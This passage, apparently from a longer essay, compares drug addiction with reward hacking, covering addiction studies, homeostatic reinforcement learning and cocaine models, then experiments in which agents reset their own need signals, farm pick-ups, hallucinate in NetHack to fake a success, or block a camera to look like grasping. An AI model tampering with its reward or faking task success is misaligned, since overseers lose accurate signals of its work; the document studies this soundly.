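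*Addiction as a brain disease revised* (Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues, 2021) argues that many people who seem to recover in such surveys were never addicted in the clinical sense. It cites a study in which interviewers asked the same people twice, five years apart, whether they had ever been dependent on alcohol. Anyone correctly diagnosed the first time should have been diagnosed again, because the question covered their whole life. Among people recruited from treatment units, about 90% of the women and 95% of the men diagnosed the first time were diagnosed again. In a sample from the general population, only about 30% of the women and 65% of the men were. Some apparent recoveries therefore probably reflect mild cases or mistaken diagnoses.

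The table also leaves out opioids, for which the outlook is much worse. Heilig and colleagues put the long-term death rate of people with opioid addiction at about 15 times that of the general population. Among those still alive after 10 to 30 years, fewer than 30% have stably given up opioids. An Australian study, *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health*, found more hopeful results. Among its participants with heroin dependence, the share who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7% at the start to 24.4% after 18 to 20 years, and nearly all of that fall came in the first 11 years. These results can both be right, because someone who has gone a month without heroin may not have given it up for good.

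Surveys miss addicts who have died, which makes recovery look more common than it is. Suppose 100 people are addicted to heroin, 20 die and 50 quit. A survey of the 80 survivors would put the recovery rate at 62.5%, although only half of the original group recovered. Heyman thinks too few addicts were dead or missing to change the overall trends in his data, which is more plausible for cannabis than for heroin.

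The CDC, the US public health agency, estimates that drug overdoses killed 67,798 people in the United States in the 12 months to March 2026, or about 186 a day. That was 12.3% fewer than in the previous 12 months, and the agency's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports three consecutive years of decline. *It's Official* (Post, 2026) puts the rate at 20.5 deaths per 100,000 people in December 2025, down from a peak of 33.7 in June 2023. Not everyone who dies of an overdose was addicted, and deaths can fall without anyone quitting if drugs become less dangerous or help arrives sooner.

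### Soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam

The most famous evidence that people can stop using heroin comes from the Vietnam War. In 1971 two US congressmen came back from Vietnam claiming that 10% to 15% of American servicemen there were addicted to heroin. President Nixon's drug adviser, Jerome Jaffe, arranged for the army to test soldiers' urine before they went home. Anyone who tested positive for opiates had to stay two more weeks for detoxification. Jaffe also asked the researcher Lee Robins to find out what happened to the men afterwards.

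*Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) reports that Robins took a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned from Vietnam in September 1971, and another 450 who had tested positive that month. Her team interviewed 95% of the men 8 to 12 months after their return and got urine samples from 92%. The test results generally agreed with what the men had said.

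In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used enough opiates to have withdrawal symptoms for at least two days. After coming home, 10% used heroin, and just under 1% became addicted again. That 1% is a share of all the veterans, including those who had never touched heroin, though people often quote it as the relapse rate. Among the roughly 20% who had been addicted, the rate is about 5%, the figure *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* takes from Robins's later account. Over three years, 5% of all the veterans were addicted at some point.

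Even so, the result was astonishing, because earlier studies had found that more than 90% of heroin addicts treated in the United States relapsed within a year. Some people at first suspected a cover-up.

Hall and Weier attribute the difference mainly to the price, purity, availability and acceptability of heroin in the two countries. In Vietnam it was about 90% pure and a habit cost $6 a day, so men could smoke it. At home a $20 bag was about 10% pure, and injecting was the only efficient way to use it. The soldiers had also used heroin to cope with boredom, homesickness and bad sleep, and some of these problems ended when they went home. Another possible reason, based on incentive-sensitization theory, is that the men had left behind the places and people that triggered their urges.

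But most veterans said they could easily get heroin where they lived. When Robins asked why they didn't use it, they mainly mentioned fear of addiction, damage to their health or arrest, and the strong disapproval of friends and family.

The veterans were also easier cases than most heroin addicts. Only 9% of users in Vietnam had mainly injected the drug, and most had used it less than daily and for under a year. The men who became addicted again had typically used opiates or other illegal drugs before the war and had injected heroin during it. The few of them who sought treatment relapsed as often as other patients. Some men may also have replaced heroin with alcohol. Three years after their return, more than a third of veterans had a major problem with alcohol, and the problem was worst among those who had used heroin in Vietnam.

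The study is strong evidence that surroundings can matter more than having a body. The men had the same bodies and largely the same histories, yet their rate of addiction fell from high to very low within months. The study is weaker evidence for Kiefer, because a simple reward maximizer would also cut back when a drug became more expensive, less potent and more likely to lead to prison.

### Choice or brain disease?

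Heyman treats results like these as evidence that addiction is a matter of choice. People who quit often say that they wanted to be better parents, make their own parents proud or stop embarrassing their families. Money and fear of the courts matter too. These motives don't cure Alzheimer's disease or diabetes. In the survey behind the remission figures, only 16% of currently dependent people were in any kind of treatment, even counting self-help groups, so most of those who quit must have done so without professional help.

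He also explains how someone can choose freely each day and still end up addicted. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 5 to a man who hasn't used a drug recently, and a day on the drug is worth 6. Each drug day in the past ten lowers the value of both kinds of day by 0.4. On any given day, using the drug is still worth 1 more than not using it, so he takes it. After ten days on the drug, another drug day is worth only 2 to him. If he stops, his first day off is worth 1, and he doesn't exceed the 2 he was used to until the fourth. After ten days off, he is back to 5.

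Psychologists call this kind of short-sighted choice melioration. In an experiment by Heyman and Richard Herrnstein, subjects drifted into the pattern of choices that gave them the lowest possible rate of reward. Heyman and a colleague also found that current and former heavy drug users were more likely than other people to choose this way. Heyman argues that people quit when they start to judge the drug over a longer period, or by its effects on others.

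If Heyman is right, though, many people quit in a way that a reinforcement learner could copy. In this example, a program that looks only one day ahead would stay on the drug, while one that gave enough weight to later rewards would stop without changing what it values.

Heilig and colleagues reply that Heyman's side attacks a view they don't hold. They claim that the addicted brain makes bad choices more likely, even when better options are available and the person's life is at stake, not that addicts literally can't do otherwise. They accept that people with addictions respond to incentives and choose well much, perhaps most, of the time. They also argue that choices must come from the brain.

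That last question doesn't settle much, because Heyman agrees that the brain produces voluntary behaviour too. The important disagreement is whether a drug damages a person's ability to choose, or whether people with an ordinary ability to choose make bad decisions about something that is rewarding now and harmful later.

Heilig and colleagues estimate that alcohol addiction is about 50% heritable. Heyman points out that religious and political beliefs are also heritable, and nobody considers them compulsive. Heilig and colleagues reply that genes shape both healthy and diseased organs, so genetic influence on ordinary behaviour doesn't rule out addiction being a disease.

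Heyman wrote in 2013 that no published study had shown that drug-induced brain changes cause compulsive use. Two years later, Pascoli and colleagues provided part of that evidence in mice. When they inhibited neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, fewer animals kept pressing a lever despite shocks. Heilig and colleagues concede that human brain scans mostly show correlations, and that many of the differences found in addiction also appear in other psychiatric disorders.

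The two sides have also looked at different people. *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* cites relapse rates of 40% to 60% among treated patients and argues that clinicians see the hard cases, who often have other psychiatric disorders. Heyman makes a similar point about older studies of patients in prison hospitals, many of whom were unmarried and had little education or work. Heilig and colleagues are right that such patients need long-term treatment, but, as Heyman correctly argues, they aren't typical of everyone who meets the criteria for addiction.

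Lewis (2017), in *Addiction and the Brain*, takes a third position, accepting the brain changes but calling addiction deep learning rather than disease. He thinks the changes resemble those that follow any strongly motivated pursuit, including falling in love. *Beyond the brain circuit*, a more recent review, also concludes that an addicted brain has adapted to particular conditions and can adapt again. This position best explains the veterans, though it is less obviously true of someone who has injected heroin for thirty years.

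### Paying people to stop

Contingency management tests the choice account directly. A clinic rewards patients for staying off a drug, usually after a urine test shows that they have. In an early trial, Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1991) offered cocaine addicts cash incentives and education about drugs. According to *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*, these patients stayed abstinent significantly longer than patients in a 12-step programme, the approach used by Alcoholics Anonymous. Because the first group got both money and education, the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the money.

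Heilig and colleagues accept that the method works and that it shows patients still respond to incentives. They add that a person's state matters. In 1940, Spragg found that chimpanzees normally chose a banana over morphine, but chose morphine when they were dependent on it and in withdrawal.

A patient who quits because a clinic pays them to is weak evidence for Kiefer's view, since the clinic has only added a competing reward. To support his view, a person would have to reject their own desire for the drug.

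### Wanting not to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. A smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes has one. Choosing €50 over a cigarette doesn't require one, because the stronger of two ordinary desires wins.

In practice it is hard to tell whether people want to quit because they dislike being ruled by a craving or because they want to avoid its consequences, since a craving is also a nuisance. If a pill could remove the craving for good, most smokers who took it would do so for their health or money. A better test would be to offer the pill after making cigarettes free, harmless and acceptable to everyone. Someone who had only wanted to avoid the harm, expense or disapproval would now refuse it, while someone who disliked being ruled by a craving might still accept. An agent that valued only the drug's effect would refuse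 the pill in either case, because taking it would lead the agent to stop using the drug and lose that effect.

Some people act on such wishes by binding themselves in advance. A person with an alcohol problem can take disulfiram, which makes people feel very ill if they drink. The formula from the rat experiments, *V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*), shows why someone might do this. Suppose a woman can have a drink worth 4 at eight in the evening or a clear head worth 10 twelve hours later, and *k* is 0.2 per hour. At ten that morning, the drink is worth 1.33 to her and the clear head 1.85, so she plans to stay sober. At eight in the evening, the drink is worth 4 and the clear head only 2.94, so she drinks. If she took disulfiram in the morning and expects the sickness to take 3 off the value of the drink, it is worth only 1, so she doesn't drink.

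Preferences that change with time are enough to explain this, as with the woman who asked her family to limit her access to her stimulator. Heilig and colleagues also regard such unstable preferences as typical of addiction. A program that discounted rewards in a way that made its preferences change like this would have the same reason to take the tablet, but one that discounted by a constant factor γ would not. So self-binding isn't yet evidence that people can step outside their preferences and judge them.

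The veterans' fear of addiction may support Kiefer's argument better. Several of their other reasons for avoiding heroin, such as prison and ill health, were ordinary deterrents, but a man who avoids it because he is afraid of becoming addicted is partly protecting what he will want later. Similarly, an addict who quits to become a better parent is judging his drug use against an idea of the person he should be. Kiefer grants that people rarely change their deeper motives quickly or directly and that doing so usually takes sustained effort, which is consistent with most recoveries taking years.

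The father may always have valued his children and only now noticed how his drug use harms them. Self-reports can't rule this out, and people tend to give better reasons for a decision afterwards than they had at the time. One human case also wouldn't show that machines are different, because a program with several goals could likewise reject one that was crowding out the rest.

Recovery shows fairly clearly that people can come to reject a drug they could still get, and that they often need outside support to keep to that decision. In the Australian heroin study, people who had entered residential rehabilitation had 1.64 times the odds of being off heroin in the past month, although they may have been more determined to begin with. Time spent on maintenance treatment, in which patients take a replacement such as methadone, made no clear difference in that study. Heilig and colleagues report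 that staying in treatment is associated with a better chance of abstinence. Perhaps the Australian result differed because the people who stayed longest were also the most severely addicted.

People who never see a clinician may still have a lot of help from those around them. Heyman notes that single people stay addicted longer than married ones, and that people with more schooling and higher incomes are more likely to quit. A wife who threatens to leave gives an addict more to lose by using, and an employer who keeps a job open gives him more to gain by stopping. An addict's own reasons for quitting may be real, but they seem to work better when other people reinforce them.

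## Rewards tied to bodily needs, in rats on cocaine and in artificial agents

Food loses its appeal as hunger fades, so people rarely need help to stop eating dinner, though they often need help to stop taking a drug. If every reward lost its appeal as a need was met, an agent might have little to gain from hacking one. This is the reasoning behind the claim that bounded bodily needs remove the incentive to reward hack. The well-fed rats that kept pressing for brain stimulation are evidence against the claim, but their electrodes seem to have bypassed the body's needs. A fairer test uses a reward that comes entirely from relieving a need.

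### Reward as the relief of a need

The standard theory of such rewards comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They describe an animal's internal state *H* as a list of quantities, such as blood sugar, temperature and water, each with its own set point. The drive *D* measures how far the whole state is from its set points, and reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

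$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose an animal has one need, its drive is the square of its distance from the set point, and each pellet raises its level by 1 unit. If it starts 3 units short, its drive is 9. The first pellet lowers the drive to 4, giving a reward of 5. The second gives a reward of 3 and the third a reward of 1. A fourth would overshoot the set point and give a reward of −1, so the animal does best to stop at three.

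The three rewards add up to 9, the drive the animal started with. This is no accident, because when the rewards are added over any stretch of time, every drive except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

This sum telescopes, and since the drive can't be negative, the total can never exceed *D*₀. An agent can't increase its total reward by making itself hungry and then eating, because it loses as much reward getting hungry as it gains from the meal.

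By that calculation, an animal at its set point could let its drive rise to 4 and then bring it back to 0, for rewards of −4 and +4, and be no worse off than one that never left it. But with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the later reward is worth only 3.6, so the animal ends up 0.4 worse off. Keramati and Gutkin proved that with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the discounted sum of deviations smallest. They suggest that this is one reason animals discount the future.

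The theory also offers an explanation of how animals learn to avoid fatal states, since no animal can learn from its own death. In one simulation, an agent with no prior knowledge started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time. Each step further away brought a small punishment, so the agent learned to avoid extreme states without visiting them. Over a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. This kind of learning works because the agent moves in small, reversible steps. It would not protect an animal from a fatal overdose, which takes it from safety to death in a single step.

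### Animals judge relief by taste

A real animal can't wait for digestion to find out how much a meal has helped it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it estimates the relief from taste and smell, and they cite an old experiment on thirsty animals as evidence. The animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one, which gave some animals water by mouth and others the same amount directly into the stomach. Only the animals that could taste the water learned to peck the yellow key. Yet in a related test, water satisfied thirst equally well by either route, which suggests that animals learn very little from relief they cannot sense.

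So even a reward that serves a bodily need reaches the learner through a proxy. On this account, rats drink saccharin because its taste leads them to overestimate how much it will relieve their hunger. The proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable holds only if such estimates are right on average.

Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus *T* to the reward for each serving of very tasty food. If the drive is again the square of the gap and each serving contains *K* units of nutrition, the animal behaves as if its set point were *T*/2*K* higher. With a *T* of 2 and a *K* of 1, it aims for one unit more than its body needs. The bonus also removes the cap on total reward, because the body keeps burning energy, so the animal can keep eating, and each serving adds *T* to the reward from reducing the drive.

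The theory covers only rewards that correspond to a need the body regulates. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending it to companionship and novelty remains a challenge, so a guarantee based on it would not cover some of the most important things that people and animals pursue.

### The case for building machines with bounded needs

Some researchers think machines would be safer with goals of this kind. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas argues that nothing in biology resembles the usual picture of an AI system maximizing one quantity forever, because in biology too much of a good thing is harmful in itself. He proposes giving a machine several goals, each with a target, and penalizing it by the square of its distance from each target. A machine asked for 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then stop.

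Squaring the gaps penalizes one large failure more than several small ones that add up to the same total. Suppose an agent has two needs, with gaps that total 4 units. If the whole gap is in one need, the penalty is 16, but if each need has a gap of 2, the penalty is only 8. An agent that just added up the gaps would rate the two cases equally, and might pursue whichever need was easier to meet. Pihlakas points out that eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. He also expects an agent whose needs are all met to have little reason to resist being switched off or given new targets.

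This is a good argument against extreme behaviour, and human thirst supports it, since very few people harm themselves by drinking too much water. But it mainly concerns how much an agent will pursue, and an agent that wants a reading of exactly 100 paperclips can still get it by changing the reading. Pihlakas says that an agent should not cause changes in its own targets, and that the details of preventing this still need work.

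He also notes that a goal can be bounded at any one moment and still have no limit over time. A person's need for novelty, for example, may be satisfied today and return tomorrow. The cap on total reward doesn't limit consumption either, because relieving a need brings reward each time the need returns. An agent can therefore consume without end while its total reward stays below *D*₀.

### Cocaine and a set point that moves

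Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, use the same theory to explain why rats take more and more cocaine. They suppose that the brain regulates an internal variable, probably linked to dopamine's effects in the nucleus accumbens, much as it regulates temperature. A dose of cocaine quickly raises this variable, which falls again as the body clears the drug. If the variable is below its set point, the dose is rewarding because it closes the gap. But each dose also slightly raises the set point, which comes down only slowly when the rat has no cocaine.

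The model is mainly meant to reproduce an experiment in which some rats had access to cocaine for one hour a day and others for six. Intake stayed low and steady in the one-hour group, but in the six-hour group it rose over the following days until it was three times as high.

A toy calculation shows how the model produces this difference. Suppose each hour of use raises the set point by 7 units, and each hour without cocaine lowers it by 1, though never below its original level. A rat with one hour a day gains 7 units and has 23 hours to lose them, so it starts each day at its original set point. With three hours, it gains 21 and loses 21, so it still ends up where it started. With six hours, it gains 42 and loses only 18, so its set point rises by 24 a day until it reaches a biological ceiling. Similarly, real rats' intake did not escalate with one or three hours a day, but it did with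 six, and it rose even faster with twelve.

A higher set point requires more cocaine because the body clears a roughly constant fraction of the drug in it each minute. If that fraction is 10%, a rat holding its level at 100 units loses 10 units a minute, and one holding it at 200 loses 20. With doses of 20 units, the first rat needs a dose every two minutes and the second needs one every minute.

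With a single set of parameter values, the model reproduces several other results:

- Rats press quickly at the start of a session, when they have no cocaine in their bodies, and then space their doses regularly.
- When each dose is larger, they take fewer doses, and their total intake hardly changes.
- Cutting access from six hours to one gradually brings intake down.
- When foot shocks accompany the cocaine, both groups cut their intake sharply. Once the shocks stop, the rats used to six hours soon return to their old rate, but the others stay wary for at least three sessions.
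- A free injection of cocaine makes rats resume pressing a lever that no longer delivers any. After a large injection they wait 5 to 10 minutes first.

In the model, the rats wait because the injection pushes the variable above its set point, so more cocaine would widen the gap. In the model, the gap also explains how the rats respond to shocks. Rats with long access have a bigger gap to close, so they occasionally risk a press and discover that the shocks have ended.

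Besides fitting known results, Keramati and colleagues tested a new prediction. In older models, a rat takes a dose as soon as its cocaine level falls to a threshold. In the new model, the rat tries to stay close to a set point on average, so it lets the level fall somewhat below that point before taking a dose that raises it above. If the doses suddenly shrink, the next one will leave the rat short, and it should take several in quick succession to catch up. The researchers gave 21 rats doses of 1 milligram for an hour and then doses of 0.125 milligrams. As predicted, the first two intervals between doses after the change were shorter than the later ones. However, animals often respond faster for a while when an expected reward shrinks or disappears, so the burst may have a simpler cause.

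In this model, unlike Redish's, a rat can have had enough cocaine for now. The value of the next dose falls to zero at the set point and recovers as the drug wears off, which accounts for the regular spacing between doses. Keramati and colleagues argue that habit can't explain this spacing either, because a rat acting out of habit would keep pressing past the set point, then stop for too long.

One weakness of the model is that the gap has been measured only through the drug taking it is supposed to explain, a problem it shares with the κ model of "wanting". One simple version of the idea also implies that rats' resting dopamine levels should be lower after escalation, but researchers have not found this. And a rat with no gap to begin with should find cocaine worthless, yet most laboratory rats learn to take it. Keramati and colleagues suggest that life in a bare cage leaves most rats with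 a deficit, and cite Rat Park and later experiments in which company or other rewards reduced drug use. Such a deficit would explain why good alternatives protect rats so well, but these results also fit most other theories of addiction.

If the model is right, a bounded need gave the rats their incentive to take cocaine. Like a well-designed homeostatic agent, they were closing the gap between an internal variable and its set point by the quickest available means, but the drug widened the gap each time. Judged by health, this is reward tampering, because the drug changes the internal variable directly while doing nothing for the body.

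### Appetite drugs and alcohol

Bodily signals can also reduce the appeal of a drug. After a meal, the gut releases the hormone GLP-1, which helps reduce appetite. Semaglutide, a medicine for diabetes and obesity, mimics GLP-1. Some patients who took semaglutide to lose weight reported also losing interest in alcohol, and researchers began to test whether the medicine was the cause.

*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) compared weekly injections of semaglutide with a placebo. According to the review *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes*, people on semaglutide had fewer drinks on the days when they drank, and they craved alcohol less. Their number of heavy drinking days also fell over time. But the number of drinks averaged over all days, including days without alcohol, did not differ significantly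 between the groups. Semaglutide may therefore have done more to help people stop after a few drinks than to keep them from starting, as one would expect of a drug that mimics a signal that normally ends a meal.

Other medicines of the same type have had mixed results. An earlier trial gave exenatide or a placebo for 26 weeks to 127 patients seeking treatment for alcohol use disorder. Exenatide did not significantly reduce heavy drinking overall, and only 58 patients completed the trial, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. Another review, *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, reports that the drug weakened the brain's response to alcohol cues such as pictures, and that heavy drinking fell mainly in obese patients. In a secondary analysis of a third trial, people taking dulaglutide were drinking about 29% less than those on placebo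 after 12 weeks.

Health records suggest a larger effect. *Associations of semaglutide with incidence and recurrence of alcohol use disorder* (2024) examined 83,825 patients with obesity, comparing those who took semaglutide with those who took other weight-loss medicines. Over a year, those on semaglutide had a 50% to 56% lower risk of developing alcohol use disorder or having it return. But doctors and patients had chosen the medicines, so the groups may have differed in ways the records did not capture. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* lists several more trials that should show how large the effect is, including a completed one that compared semaglutide tablets with a placebo in 135 participants.

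These results seem at odds with Shizgal and Conover's finding that a full stomach hardly changed the value of brain stimulation. One possible reason is that alcohol is swallowed and contains calories, so the brain may partly treat it as food, whereas an electrode acts at a later stage in the brain's processing of reward. The medicines can also cause nausea, which could reduce drinking without changing how rewarding alcohol is. And a weekly injection keeps the signal high for days, which no meal does. The trials therefore show that a bodily signal can restrain drug use when doctors strengthen it. Many people drink heavily with dinner, and the trials don't show that ordinary fullness protects anyone from alcoholism.

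Semaglutide also makes people less hungry without feeding them. Patients take it under a doctor's supervision because they judge that their appetite is too high for their health. An agent that could quiet all its needs at will, without any such judgement, might stop doing what those needs were meant to make it do.

### Agents that could reset their own needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with small programs playing simple maze games. In one game, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earned nearly 1 point for reaching the goal quickly and nothing for failing. It also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly. The drive was the sum of their squares, so it started at 0.75, and the agent earned a reward whenever the drive fell.

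The needs were meant to help the agent reach the goal. Picking up the key and opening the door relieved them, so the agent got some reward along the way. In the standard version of the key-and-door game, agents with these needs solved the task in all 20 runs, while agents rewarded only for reaching the goal solved it in 11.

Metoyer then gave the agents one more action, which set all three needs to zero. This is what Everitt and colleagues call tampering with the information the reward function receives.

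The telescoping sum limits what an agent can gain this way. Pressing the reset at the start gives a reward of 0.75, and later presses cannot raise the total reward from relief above that. An agent that never reached the goal could therefore collect at most 0.75, while one that pressed once and then went to the goal would collect about 1.7, since the shortest solution typically took 17 steps. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each game and found that solving the task yielded more reward than any way of not solving it in every layout. The best policy tampered once or twice and still reached the goal.

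The agents learned nothing like this policy. Across four versions of the key-and-door game, they succeeded in 2 of 80 runs with the reset available and 71 of 80 without it. In a second game, where the agent had to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. Metoyer had expected about 6 successes in that game.

These agents did not press the reset very often, unlike an addict at a lever. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on between 6% and 27%, depending on the version, and the rest of their behaviour was close to random too. They usually picked up the key, but they opened the door in only about one episode in six. When Metoyer replayed their behaviour, they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum reward available from relief, but less than half of the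 total reward that a good solution would have collected.

So the agents failed to learn a task even though learning it would have earned them more reward. Under the test that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, this is not quite reward hacking, because the test concerns the policy with the highest reward, which here reaches the goal. But if the need signal alone is the proxy, the agents got nearly the maximum from it while defeating its purpose of leading them to the goal.

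Metoyer suggests an explanation but notes that it is untested. Even an agent that acts at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, so its needs stay low without any learning. The agent is often rewarded for relieving its needs but rarely for reaching the goal, and the learning algorithm may lose the rare signal among the frequent ones. The training records are consistent with this. Of the 80 agents, 79 reached the goal at some point, typically within the first 30,000 of two million steps, but hardly any learned the route.

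### A small price for pressing

Metoyer also charged the agents for each press, with these results in the key-and-door game:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 | – |

Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep tampering despite a penalty of 0.1 and would solve the task in about 3 of 20 runs. They solved it in every run, though they learned more slowly than agents with no reset. In a simplified version of the game, an ideal agent would stop tampering once the penalty exceeded about 0.011, because tampering gained it very little even without the penalty.

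Two thirds of Pascoli and colleagues' mice kept pressing for light stimulation of their dopamine neurons despite electric shocks. But the mice had pressed freely for 12 days before the first shock, while the programs received a penalty for every press from the start of training. Keramati and Gutkin's earlier work on layered habits suggests that this order matters a great deal for animals. A closer comparison would let the programs press without penalty through a long training period before introducing one.

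### Several needs did not always balance one another

Some of Metoyer's agents found a different trick that didn't involve a reset. They repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp things. This is proxy exploitation rather than tampering. It became more common as the needs grew faster, with none of the agents doing it at the slowest rates and 18 of 20 doing it at one of the faster rates.

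At the fastest rate of growth, these agents kept the need to grasp fairly low while their other two needs stayed near their maximum. Pihlakas expects an agent with several needs to be unable to neglect most of them for the sake of one. The agents ended each episode with a total of about −1.3 to −1.5 from their needs. The squared penalty made this a poor strategy, as Pihlakas says it should, but the agents had not learned to avoid it. In the second game, agents also picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but they later stopped and solved the task.

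Another result favours bounded rewards. In a version where no agent with bounded needs used the key trick, Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed, uncapped bonus for each event. All 20 agents then farmed the bonus, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. A cap seems to weaken the incentive for this kind of exploitation, but it can't guarantee that an agent will find the better option.

The experiments were small, using two grid worlds and one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout. The failing agents behaved almost at random, so a different exploration setting might have changed the outcome. The reset was always within reach, which is rarely true of a real system's reward. Metoyer wrote down most of the predictions before training and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. Metoyer makes no claim about rewards that evolved in animals.

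### Are simulated needs real needs?

An embodiment theorist can object that these agents never needed anything. An agent's "need" to open doors is a number chosen by a programmer, and nothing happens to the program when that number reaches its maximum. The need is gone when the agent sets the number to zero, whereas a rat that suppresses its hunger still runs out of energy. Heylighen would add that even a robot with a real battery has nothing at stake in the way a cell does.

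The objection identifies an important difference between Metoyer's games and animals. In the games, a need and its measurement are the same thing, so tampering with the measurement satisfies the need completely. An animal's energy store is separate from the signals that track it. An animal that tampers with those signals will eventually suffer, because the store keeps shrinking whatever the signals do.

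But the animal has to learn from the signals, as the thirsty animals did when they ignored a key that put water directly into their stomachs. It may not learn from harm that arrives late or that the tampering hides. Cocaine suppresses appetite, which may be one reason Aigner and Balster's monkeys kept choosing it over food as they lost weight. Tampering is dangerous because the store is separate from the signal, and the same separation lets the animal tamper without immediate punishment.

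The difference can't lie in the mathematics, either. Keramati and Gutkin show that their drive can be read as surprise in Friston's sense, with

$$D(H) = -\ln p(H)$$

up to a constant, where *p*(*H*) is how often a creature of that kind is found in state *H*. An agent that keeps its drive low is also keeping itself in the states that are normal for it, which is how Friston and colleagues describe living things. A program can do this as well as a rat can. If the rat is safer, the reason must be something physical about its body.

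Christov-Moore and colleagues' version of the embodiment account suggests how to test this. A researcher could give a simulated agent an energy store that it needs in order to move and a separate gauge that determines its reward, then let it reset the gauge. An agent that reset the gauge too often would run out of energy and lose any reward it might have earned later. If agents learned to leave the gauge alone, vulnerability would have protected them, though through ordinary learning from reward and without living tissue. If they kept resetting it until they could no longer move, vulnerability alone would not be enough to protect them.

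Kiefer and Heylighen could set aside either result because the agent was only a simulation. That would be consistent with their views, but it would mean that bounded needs alone don't prevent reward hacking, and that any protection depends on the living body that has them. The rats whose cocaine intake tripled had living bodies. If the set-point model is right, they also had a bounded need, and they took more of the drug because they were trying to satisfy it.

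## Reward hacking in machines without living bodies

A living body isn't enough to prevent reward hacking, but it could still be necessary. If it is, then no change to a program's reward, instructions or training should stop the program from hacking, and engineers have tried all three kinds of change.

### Curious programs that stopped exploring

Some programs already have what engineers call intrinsic motivation. The usual example is curiosity, a reward the agent gets for seeing something new.

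*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In one, a programmer named Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. It can take a player tens of thousands of actions to earn a reward in the game, so Whidden added a reward for novelty. The software stored shrunken screenshots, and whenever the current screen didn't closely match any of them, it rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

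The agent soon left the first room and went outdoors, but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and people kept combining into new screens. Engineers call this the noisy-TV problem, because a television showing random static would also keep such an agent watching, much as a slot machine keeps a gambler playing.

Whidden solved the problem by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new. Suppose ten things on the screen each switch between two positions. If any change counts, the agent can collect 1,024 rewards without going anywhere. If a new screen must differ from every stored one in at least five of the ten, the agent can collect at most 12. Reaching a new town changes almost the whole screen, so the agent still earns a reward for it.

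Empowerment, which Guckelsberger and Salge hoped would meet the enactivist standard, has a similar weakness. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an agent rewarded for empowerment could stay in a small area where it can switch between many states. In an open room where the agent can move in four directions, every square away from the walls gives it 2 bits of empowerment. A doorway gives it only about 1.58 bits, because two of the four moves run into the frame and leave the agent where it is. An agent that looks one step ahead would lose some empowerment by leaving the room. Belikov proposes testing whether limited energy would push agents to leave such areas, which is close to what Christov-Moore and colleagues recommend.

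Better exploration can also lead an agent to a hack. In a 2024 experiment described by Dharna and colleagues, Klissarov and colleagues trained a program to play NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, by rewarding it for what a language model judged to be progress. The task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. The program succeeded an unprecedented 40% of the time, but it did so without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate, so that every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance. Often a monster next to the player eventually looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success.

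This is reward tampering, because the program corrupted the information that the reward function received. The resemblance to drug use is limited, because the hallucination corrupted only the input to the code that checked for success, whereas a drug in Redish's model corrupts the user's own learning signal. Earlier programs had not found the NetHack trick, and Klissarov and colleagues suspected that theirs found it because it explored more of the game.

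### Limbs and physical circuits

Having limbs doesn't prevent reward hacking either. In a 2017 experiment described by Dharna and colleagues, people compared pairs of video clips of a robotic claw and chose the one where it seemed closer to grasping an object. The researchers trained the claw with a reward learned from these choices. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

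Kiefer could object that ordinary digital software controlled the claw, but in 2002 Bird and Layzell ran a similar experiment on a physical circuit. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many designs and builds new ones from the best, to set the switches between transistors on a board. They wanted the circuit to produce a steady wave of 25,000 cycles a second, and deliberately left out the capacitors that normally set a circuit's timing.

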